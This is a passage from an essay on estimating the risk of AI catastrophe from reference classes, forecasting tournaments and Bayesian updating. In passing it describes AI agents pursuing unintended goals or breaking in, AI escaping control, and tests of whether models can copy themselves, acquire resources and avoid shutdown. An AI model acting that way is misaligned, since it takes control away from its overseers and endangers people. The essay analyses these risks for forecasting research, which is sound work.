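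He also weighted the classes by judgement, starting from equal weights and reducing them for estimates that largely repeated each other. He gave the most weight to the arrival of more capable species, the next most to hazards such as asteroids, and far less to the rest. Equal weights for his five classes would have given an arithmetic average of about 2.6% and a geometric average of about 0.09%. His weights raised the arithmetic average and lowered the geometric one, because the species class has the highest arithmetic average and the hazards have by far the lowest averages of both kinds. Weights of 50% for species, 37% for hazards and 13% for everything else come close to reproducing both of his figures. With those weights, the species class accounts for more than 90% of the 3.75% arithmetic average.

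The arithmetic mean seems better for classes this different, because they are rival accounts of what AI is like. If AI would treat people as people treated mammoths, asteroid statistics are irrelevant, and including them doesn't correct an error in the mammoth figure. The best counterargument is that AI may resemble several classes at once. People design it like a product, but it may pursue goals like a new species, so the true risk could lie between the estimates from those classes.

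Estimates within one class are often closer to repeated measurements. For example, Freitas-Groff's figures for the animals lost after humans arrived all describe much the same event. A forecaster could therefore take geometric means within classes and an arithmetic mean across them. With the weights above, that gives about 0.4%, which is between his two averages. This method is still imperfect, because the estimates within his species class also reflect a real dispute about whether chimpanzees belong in it.

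### Borrowing strength from a broader class

Averaging is wrong when one class is part of another, as the four builders' warnings are part of the historian's imaginary list of 100. The rates of 5% for all warnings and 50% for builders' warnings don't conflict.

Wallmann's way of blending the two rates is a form of partial pooling, which moves the estimate for a small class towards the average of a larger one. If *k* of the *n* cases in the small class had the outcome, then

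estimate = (*m* × broad rate + *k*) / (*m* + *n*)

where *m* is the weight of the broad rate, measured in cases. A weight of 20 gives 12.5% for a new builder's warning, as before. The table shows how the answer changes with the weight, and what would happen if the historian had ten times as many builders' warnings with the same success rate.

| Weight of the 5% rate | 2 of 4 builders' warnings came true | 20 of 40 came true |
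|---|---|---|
| 2 cases | 35% | 48% |
| 20 cases | 12.5% | 35% |
| 100 cases | 6.7% | 18% |

The weight reflects a belief about how much the true rates of narrow classes differ. A weight of 20 means that these rates typically differ from 5% by about 5 percentage points, while a weight of 2 means about 13 points and a weight of 100 means about 2. With hundreds of narrow classes, a statistician can measure this spread instead of guessing the weight, but for warnings about technology there is little to measure. Mazur's comparison of scientists with officials and campaigners suggests that the source of a warning matters a good deal and that the weight should be low, but it is only one comparison.

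### Giving similar cases more weight

Partial pooling treats every case within a class alike. Another approach gives each past case its own weight, according to how closely it resembles the new one:

estimate = total similarity of the cases with the outcome / total similarity of all the cases

The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, relays similar advice from the investor Michael Mauboussin. He also warns that analysts often cherry-pick comparison companies to justify a recommendation. Analysts could do the same with similarity ratings, by choosing ones that favor their recommendation.

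In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) tested related methods in two business studies. In the study of private-equity investments, forming a reference class worked better than relying on a few analogies the decision maker already knew. In the study of film revenues, combining a reference class with judgements of similarity produced better forecasts than a regression fitted to past data.

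McKinsey's *Taking the “outside view”* shows how few comparisons people use when left to themselves. The head of a major film studio usually forecast a film's revenue from one earlier film, and had never used more than two. The article also describes a private-equity group that expected a return of about 50% on an investment it was already making. When the group filled in a table of comparable investments, its forecast was more than double the return on the most similar ones. The article doesn't report what the investment eventually earned.

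Relying on one comparison can go badly wrong. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Maine after comparing the site with Milford Haven in Wales. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to show it was safe. Ten years later a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

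Green and Armstrong's own experiment used eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a threat to bomb a neighbour's dam. They disguised most of them and discarded answers from anyone who recognised a case. Experts chose among three to six possible outcomes for each conflict. Some simply made a forecast, while others listed similar past conflicts, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and noted which possible outcome it matched. The researchers then followed a fixed rule, using the outcome of the conflict each expert had rated most similar as the forecast.

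| Method | Share of forecasts that were correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Outcome of the most similar past conflict | 46% |
| The same, if the expert knew at least two and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The researchers also tried four ways of pooling all 210 past conflicts the experts had supplied. All four were 39% or 40% accurate, whether or not they used the similarity ratings. This seems to conflict with Lovallo and colleagues' finding that a class beats a few analogies, but adding the second or third case an expert recalls is different from collecting cases systematically. With only eight conflicts to forecast, the six-point difference could also be chance.

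The experiment better supports using a fixed rule. In 22 forecasts, experts predicted an outcome that contradicted the similar conflicts they had just listed. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, while the rule applied to the same experts' lists was right 45% of the time. Neither longer experience in managing conflicts nor discussing the problem with colleagues improved accuracy. However, the researchers didn't assign experts to methods at random, and the 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Experts who could recall several close parallels may have been given easier conflicts.

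### Choosing similar companies by computer

The largest test here, *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth* (Theising, Wied and Ziggel, 2022), used records of 21,808 US companies from 1950 to 2019 and did not rely on experts' similarity ratings. For each company and year, a program searched earlier years for the companies that most resembled it on one measure, such as size or profitability. The forecast was the distribution of those companies' subsequent sales growth.

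A good forecast of this kind is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. The researchers checked nine points in each forecast, from the 1% to the 99% level. The best single measure for forecasting one year ahead was the change in a company's profit margin over the previous six years. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) then matched companies on several measures at once. The table gives the average error at the nine points, in percentage points, for the best version of each method.

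| How the program chose the comparison companies | Error one year ahead | Error three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Several measures, condensed into a few | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| One measure, the past change in profit margin | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| All companies from recent years | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| Companies in the same broad industry | 0.73 | 1.58 |

Matching companies by industry, the comparison most analysts would try first, did worse than using every company. Matching on a long list of measures without condensing them produced errors 1.7 to 3.7 times as large as matching on the best single measure. The most accurate versions accepted any company that resembled the new one on at least one of the condensed measures. Theising takes this as support for the outside view, since broad and even superficial comparisons did better than requiring close matches.

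These errors look smaller than they would be in practice. The 2024 study tried 67,420 combinations of measures and settings for each forecasting period and reported the best, so some of the advantage of those combinations may be luck, although the sample is very large. Calibration is also an easy test to pass. If sales growth across companies had the same distribution every year, forecasting that distribution for every company would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't show which companies would grow.

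Theising and colleagues compared their method with analysts' forecasts for Amazon, based on its 2018 results. The 43 analysts expected sales to grow by between 14% and 23% in a year, but half of the similar companies had grown by less than 3.7%, and only about one in ten had grown by at least 23%. The researchers advised the analysts to scrutinise their reasons for expecting such high growth. Amazon's sales then grew by about 20%, so the analysts had good reasons, and a forecast near the middle of the class would have been far too low.

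### How Tom Davidson weighted classes to forecast AI's arrival

Tom Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021), published by Open Philanthropy, combined several classes to forecast when AI would be able to do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. Davidson deliberately left out nearly everything known about how AI works. In his simplest version, every year since 1956, when the field began, counts as an attempt that might have succeeded. After *n* failures,

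chance of success in the next year = 1 / (*m* + *n*)

where 1/*m* is the chance assigned to the first year. This is the same kind of formula that turns a record of safe technologies into a probability.

The reference classes that helped set *m* included ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. Davidson weighed them by judgement rather than by formula, and settled on 1/300 as a central value for *m*, with 1/1,000 and 1/100 as reasonable alternatives. With 64 years of failure by 2020, a starting value of 1/300 gives a 4% chance of success by 2036. Counting attempts by research effort or computing power instead of by year gave higher figures, because both had grown quickly. His overall central estimate was about 8%, within a range of 1% to 18%.

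Davidson also adjusted the weights of competing assumptions according to how well they fit the record. A forecaster who started from 1/300 would have given an 82% chance that such AI wouldn't arrive by 2020, compared with 12% for one who started from 1/10. If the two assumptions had equal weights in 1956, the weight of the 1/10 assumption would have fallen to 13% by 2020 because such AI hadn't arrived.

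The forecast is now mainly of historical interest, since METR and others can measure how quickly AI is improving. The reweighting was a sound idea, but it can't yet be used to estimate the risk of extinction, because years without superhuman AI are evidence about how hard it is to build, with almost no bearing on what it would do once built.

### Updating on evidence about the case

Amazon shows why a base rate can only be a starting point. Bayes' rule gives the standard way to add evidence about the particular case:

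new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Freitas-Groff recommends using likelihood ratios for AI. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the outcome will happen than if it won't. A forecaster would start from the reference classes, then estimate the ratio for each further argument about AI.

In the historian's list, the base rate of 5% means the odds that a warning came true were 1 to 19. Builders issued 2 of the 5 warnings that came true, or 40%, and 2 of the 95 that didn't, or 2.1%. A true warning was therefore 19 times as likely as a false one to have come from a builder. Multiplying odds of 1 to 19 by 19 gives even odds, or 50%, which matches the share of builders' warnings that came true (2 of 4). Choosing a narrower class and updating on a feature are two ways of using the same information.

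It is therefore easy to count the same information twice. Someone who starts with the 50% rate for builders and then multiplies the odds by 19 because the warning came from a builder gets 95%. The 12.5% from partial pooling contains a milder version of this error, because the 5% broad rate already includes the four builders' warnings. Only 3 of the other 96 warnings came true, and using that rate instead, with the same weight of 20, lowers the estimate to 10.9%.

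Double counting is harder to notice in arguments about AI. People compare AI with the arrival of humans partly because AI might pursue goals of its own. If a forecaster starts from that comparison and then raises the estimate because AI agents have pursued unintended goals, they count at least part of the same fact twice. Several break-ins by AI agents aren't independent evidence either if similar training or the same kind of faulty test caused them. Two incidents that each multiply the odds of a takeover by 1.8 would together multiply them by about 3.2 if they were independent, but by little more than 1.8 if one largely repeated the other.

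An arithmetic mean also depends on whether you average before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose new evidence multiplies the odds by nine in both the 10% class and the 0.001% class. Updating each class first gives 50% and 0.009%, with a mean of 25%. Averaging first gives 5%, which the evidence then raises to 32%. The second answer is correct, because the evidence also makes the 10% class more likely to be the right one, which the equal weights in the first calculation ignore. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 0.9% either way.

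The choice of average determines how much evidence a forecaster needs to overcome a bad starting point. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is 20%. To reach that figure, a forecaster who starts from Freitas-Groff's arithmetic average needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 6, while one who starts from his geometric average needs a ratio of nearly 800.

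### No outcomes to tune the weights

The business forecasters could use past results to choose their methods. *Forecasting earnings using k nearest neighbors*, a study of company profits, used data from 1979 to 1995 to determine how many similar companies to include and how many years of earnings to match. The best settings were 90 companies and two years. Limiting that choice to data from one period guards against overfitting. There is no such period for catastrophes caused by superhuman AI, so nobody can show that a weight of 50% on the species class is better than one of 5%.

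Some of the lessons can still apply. Forecasters can choose a rule for combining classes before they see its result, which would have helped the experts who contradicted their own lists. They can merge classes that describe the same event, and publish their weights so that others can change them, as Freitas-Groff did. The sales forecasts also show the risk of trusting the most obvious comparison, or of assuming that a longer list of matching features makes a better class.

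The measured gains in accuracy are less certain to carry over to forecasts of AI catastrophe. The tests involved strikes, takeovers and sales, where every possible outcome was fairly common or the data covered hundreds of thousands of cases. No one could observe nearly enough cases to test an estimate of extinction risk. If each arrival of superhuman AI carried a 3.75% risk of extinction, there would still be about a 5% chance of 80 arrivals in a row without one.

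## Does the method work for AI, or is AI too unlike the past?

Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against outcomes, but researchers can test forecasting from past cases on questions that resolve sooner. They have done this most thoroughly for political events. In the Good Judgment Project, a four-year tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, volunteers forecast events such as elections and wars. The researchers gave some of them less than an hour of training in several techniques, including looking for comparison classes. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) reported in *Developing expert political judgment* that the training improved accuracy scores by 6% to 11%. Because the training combined several techniques, the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from comparison classes.

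Philip Tetlock, who co-led the project, thinks even apparently unique events belong to some reference class. No country had left the euro by 2015, but a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

Most of the evidence covers short periods. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters in which the average question stayed open for 214 days. They also cite a study in which experts' 25-year forecasts beat simple extrapolation of base rates on some kinds of question, but were much less accurate than their two-year forecasts. Forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100 cover a period three times as long as those 25-year forecasts.

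### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity. They worked in teams, tried to persuade each other and wrote down their reasons. Because the forecasts couldn't be scored until 2100, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say.

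The tournament counted it as extinction if AI reduced humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, and as a catastrophe if AI killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. Rose Hadshar and the institute published these medians:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
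| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. This is weak evidence that the lower figures are right, because superforecasters did better mainly at predicting each other, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

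Many of the written arguments relied on past cases. One team wrote that the difficulty of killing nearly everyone made extinction very unlikely on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". Several teams wanted to discount new predictions of human-level AI because earlier ones had failed. Others replied that recent progress had often been faster than experts predicted. Both groups relied on the record of AI forecasts, but the first used early enthusiasts' predictions as the reference class, while the second used forecasts from the past few years.

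They also disagreed about comparisons with animals. The comparison with mammoths suggests that a more capable newcomer is deadly. One team pointed out that people have no reason to exterminate every raccoon, and argued that AI would have just as little reason to hunt down remote tribes in Papua New Guinea.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute followed the tournament with the 2023 study of 22 people. The gap may have existed because the two sides had never properly listened to each other, so the organisers arranged eight weeks of reading, online debate and video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

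The estimates changed little. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously that spring. Only one mentioned a reference class, saying they had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose.

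The two groups agreed on more than one would expect from their headline numbers. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. But they differed widely on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

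The sceptics mostly distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see real examples of dangerous behaviour. Some of the concerned group thought base rates were of little use for a technology that could change the world so much. One of them took a middle position, arguing that different reference classes give such different answers that nobody should start out extremely confident.

### Did past rates make forecasters too slow?

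The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
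| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts. In 2022, the superforecasters expected the Olympiad gold in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030.

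The four results weren't independent, because better language models contributed to all of them. If they had been independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. If they amounted to a single surprise, the ratio would be closer to 2.5 to 1.

The outside view is not clearly to blame, even though many sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. A general habit of expecting little change would have made the forecast too high.

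Simple rules based on past data also did well overall. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. That result covers all 38 questions, many about rare events or quantities that change slowly, so it doesn't show that either rule would have predicted the AI results.

Forecasts that extend AI's own trend could still underestimate its progress. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, published figures for where AI would be by the end of 2026 if the trend continued. Todd (2026) concedes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that those figures were too low. He compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

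The institute has since set up a larger panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which answers new questions every month. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's April and May 2026 forecasts for a stricter version of METR's time horizon, which requires an 80% success rate instead of 50%. This horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the superforecasters expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

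Panel members had also raised their forecasts of AI's importance since the previous summer. On a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, the superforecasters' average forecast for 2040 rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20. The superforecasters' median date for AI that outperforms most professionals at desk work was 2047, and the experts' was 2050.

The panel also forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance by 2040 and, according to Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, a 20% chance by 2030. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) used a stricter question, which required AI to work independently and a journal to publish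 the proof. The median forecast was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered.

It was hard to find a useful past rate for this question. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prizes began. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer remarks that this isn't much to go on. One solution in 25 years is about 4% a year, or an 18% chance of another within five years. The experts' 20% was close to that, whether or not they reasoned that way. But only people were working on the problems during those 25 years, so the rate was a doubtful guide to AI's chances.

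Some forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, by a group that included Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superhuman within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had reached only about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a later update raised this to about 75%. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, reports that in a separate survey at the start of 2025, forecasters as a group were about right on AI test scores, too low on companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care.

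Relying on the ordinary pace of change therefore probably led some forecasters, especially superforecasters, to predict slower AI progress than occurred, though nobody has separated its effect from other causes. The experts, who knew far more about AI, also underestimated all four tournament results.

Some figures from these surveys are also easy to misread. The experts predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the "rapid" scenario for AI progress matched events best. News reports said instead that the panel gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The institute changed the wording of its report after readers pointed this out, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

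### Being right about progress is not being right about catastrophe

The experts' better record on AI progress doesn't show that their 3% estimate was better than the superforecasters' 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy in the tournament and their views about long-term risk. The most accurate quarter weren't consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

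The four results above bear mainly on how soon very capable AI will arrive, and much less on whether it would kill everyone. In a survey after the tournament, forecasters estimated that danger more directly, by assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. So if superforecasters fully corrected their forecasts of AI progress, their estimate of extinction risk would be about four times as high, but still much lower than the experts'.

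That fourfold rise still matters. If the sceptics' date of 2450 is too late by nearly as much as their forecasts of test scores were, some of the harm they expect in later centuries should be forecast for this one. Their record of forecasting AI progress is a good reason to raise their estimates for 2100, but it can't show whether they are right about what capable AI would do.

Better forecasters may not solve this. Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans at ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly this success fades on other kinds of question. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned about the same difficulty for people before the 2022 tournament began. Forecasting tournaments improve accuracy by showing people their mistakes, but *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*,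 their paper, pointed out that feedback on existential risk comes slowly and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

### The objection that AI extinction has no reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, think these estimates are too unreliable for governments to use. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic.

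The first approach is to use past cases. They accept that no reference class is perfect and that fit is always a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might change by 20% depending on the data chosen, which is good enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to forecast, and extinction from AI is much less like anything in the record. They say we can learn nothing from animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution or deadly accidents about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

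The second way is to calculate the risk from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. There is no such theory for AI, which leaves the forecaster's own judgement. People might trust that judgement if the forecaster had a good record.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record can't reveal whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does the same, but never goes below 1%. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The calculation then goes as follows:

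1. Call G's minimum *ε*, which is 0.01. F and G differ only on events less likely than that, a fraction *ε* of the total.
2. On those events F's average advantage is roughly proportional to *ε*, so across all events it is roughly proportional to *ε*², or 1 in 10,000.
3. Luck also affects the scores. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so the average of *N* scores typically varies by √(0.1/*N*).
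4. F's advantage stands out only if this variation is much smaller than *ε*². That requires *N* to be of the order of 1/*ε*⁴, or 100 million forecasts.

With the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, the advantage shrinks to about *ε*³ and the number rises to 1/*ε*⁶, or a trillion.

The arithmetic is right, but the number is so large partly because F and G forecast different events, which makes the comparison much noisier. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the rare events, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance was one in a million, almost certainly none would happen. If the true chance of each were 1%, the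 probability that none happened would be only about 5%.

So a tournament could detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks, although it would need far more questions about rare events than the 2022 one had. The stronger part of the objection is that detecting this habit would hardly help with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody would believe a brilliant election forecaster who announced that aliens would land next year. Likewise, a forecaster might be well calibrated on bank failures and earthquakes but badly wrong about superintelligent AI.

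Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to think the estimates are too high. People who believe AI is enormously powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of a range. These biases are plausible, but nobody has measured how large they are. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention reasons for underestimating the risk, but leave them aside because they think people who want to restrict AI should have to justify their numbers.

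A reader of the essay replied that uncertainty also weakens the essay's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. It is hard to be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the danger were negligible, and the reader asked whether such policies should also help if the danger were high. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule about who has to justify a policy may be good for a democracy, but it doesn't make extinction less likely.

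### Reference class tennis

People who think some reference class fits AI often end up in what they call "reference class tennis". One side names a class that supports its conclusion, the other names one that supports the opposite, and neither has a reason to stop.

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have disagreed since 2008 about which reference class fits AI. Hanson uses past changes in economic growth, in which no small group ever outgrew the rest of the world. Yudkowsky uses the arrival of human intelligence, after which one species took over most of the planet. Sceptics cite failed prophecies of doom, while people concerned about AI cite the extinction of mammoths after humans spread.

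In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky complained that people use the phrase "outside view" to end arguments. He argued that the outside view works well when the new case closely resembles the old ones, as one student's late thesis resembles another's, but that people have to discuss the causes when these may be different. This is reasonable, but it also suits Yudkowsky, whose case for AI risk is mostly about causes and depends very little on counting past cases.

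Kokotajlo made a different complaint in a 2021 post, *Taboo "Outside View"*. He said people had stretched "outside view" to cover counting similar cases, extending trends, deferring to experts and distrusting claims that sound strange. Tetlock's research supports some of these practices well, and Kokotajlo thought the others were getting undeserved credibility from it. He suggested that people drop the term and say which method they mean. That would have helped in the 2022 tournament, where "the world usually changes slowly" and "AI test scores have been rising quickly" were both appeals to the past.

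Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* argued about which side should bear the burden of proof. One listed things that have never happened: nobody has built AI as capable as people, no cheap and easily copied technology has killed a million people, and no supply chain has run without human workers. A sceptic can point to that list, while someone who expects a catastrophe has to explain why the future will be different. The reader thought this might be why the concerned group relied on long arguments.

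Another reader agreed but said this didn't excuse the long arguments, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the reason for making them. This reader also counted it against the arguments that people chosen for their forecasting records were not persuaded. That is some evidence against the arguments, but those people earned their records on questions that resolved much sooner, and several of the concerned participants also had strong records on such questions.

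Forecasters can make disputes over reference classes fairer by publishing the weight they give each class, as Freitas-Groff did. They would still disagree about the weights, but others could question a specific weight, such as 40% for human arrival. That would lead back to the causes that Yudkowsky wanted people to discuss.

### If no class fits, is the risk high or low?

Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor are right and every reference class fits AI too badly to use. Some sceptics conclude that the risk must be tiny, because a claim without precedent needs extraordinary evidence, while some concerned people think it must be substantial, because nobody can rule out a catastrophe.

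Both conclusions need an extra assumption about what would happen by default. Many sceptics in the 22-person study described extinction as a chain of events that all have to go wrong: people build superhuman AI, it has harmful goals, it escapes control, and so on. Many concerned participants described survival as a chain of events that all have to go right. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about any step and gives each one a 50% chance, independent of the others. If extinction requires five steps, its probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If survival requires five steps, the probability of extinction is about 97%. A forecaster who knows nothing can therefore reach either number, depending on how they divide up the possibilities, as Hájek's argument would lead us to expect.

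*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects to the common feeling that any imaginable disaster deserves a probability of at least 1%. It argues that smaller disasters in the past don't guarantee a 1% or 5% chance of an unprecedented one that is orders of magnitude larger. This must be right as a general rule, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 100%. A forecaster who gave 1% to each of 200 mutually exclusive ways for the world to end would reach 200%. Most unprecedented events we can describe must therefore get low probabilities.

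But that rule is for events we consider only because somebody imagined them. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that confident dismissals of AI risk are unreasonable because nothing in principle prevents people from building superintelligent AI, and they will probably do so eventually. Companies are spending heavily on making AI more capable, whereas nobody is working to bring about an alien landing. This is a good reason to treat AI differently from an arbitrary story about the end of the world. But it bears mostly on whether such AI will exist, not on whether people could control it, so it isn't enough to give a probability of catastrophe.

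The lack of a good reference class therefore supports neither a high estimate nor a low one, and support for either has to come from evidence about AI itself. It does remove one source of evidence, so a forecaster who was relying on that source should become less certain. This counts against both Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom and the starting estimate of one in a billion from the most confident sceptic in the 22-person study.

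Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants which events before 2030 would change their minds about the risk from AI. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The median sceptic thought this only 1% likely, but said it would raise their estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The median concerned participant thought it 25% likely, and would lower their estimate of catastrophe from 25% to about 23% if it didn't happen. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between their estimates.

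Even people who agree about the evidence might disagree widely about the risk. The researchers asked the concerned group to imagine that AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. One participant said the chance of extinction would then be 90%, and another said 6%.
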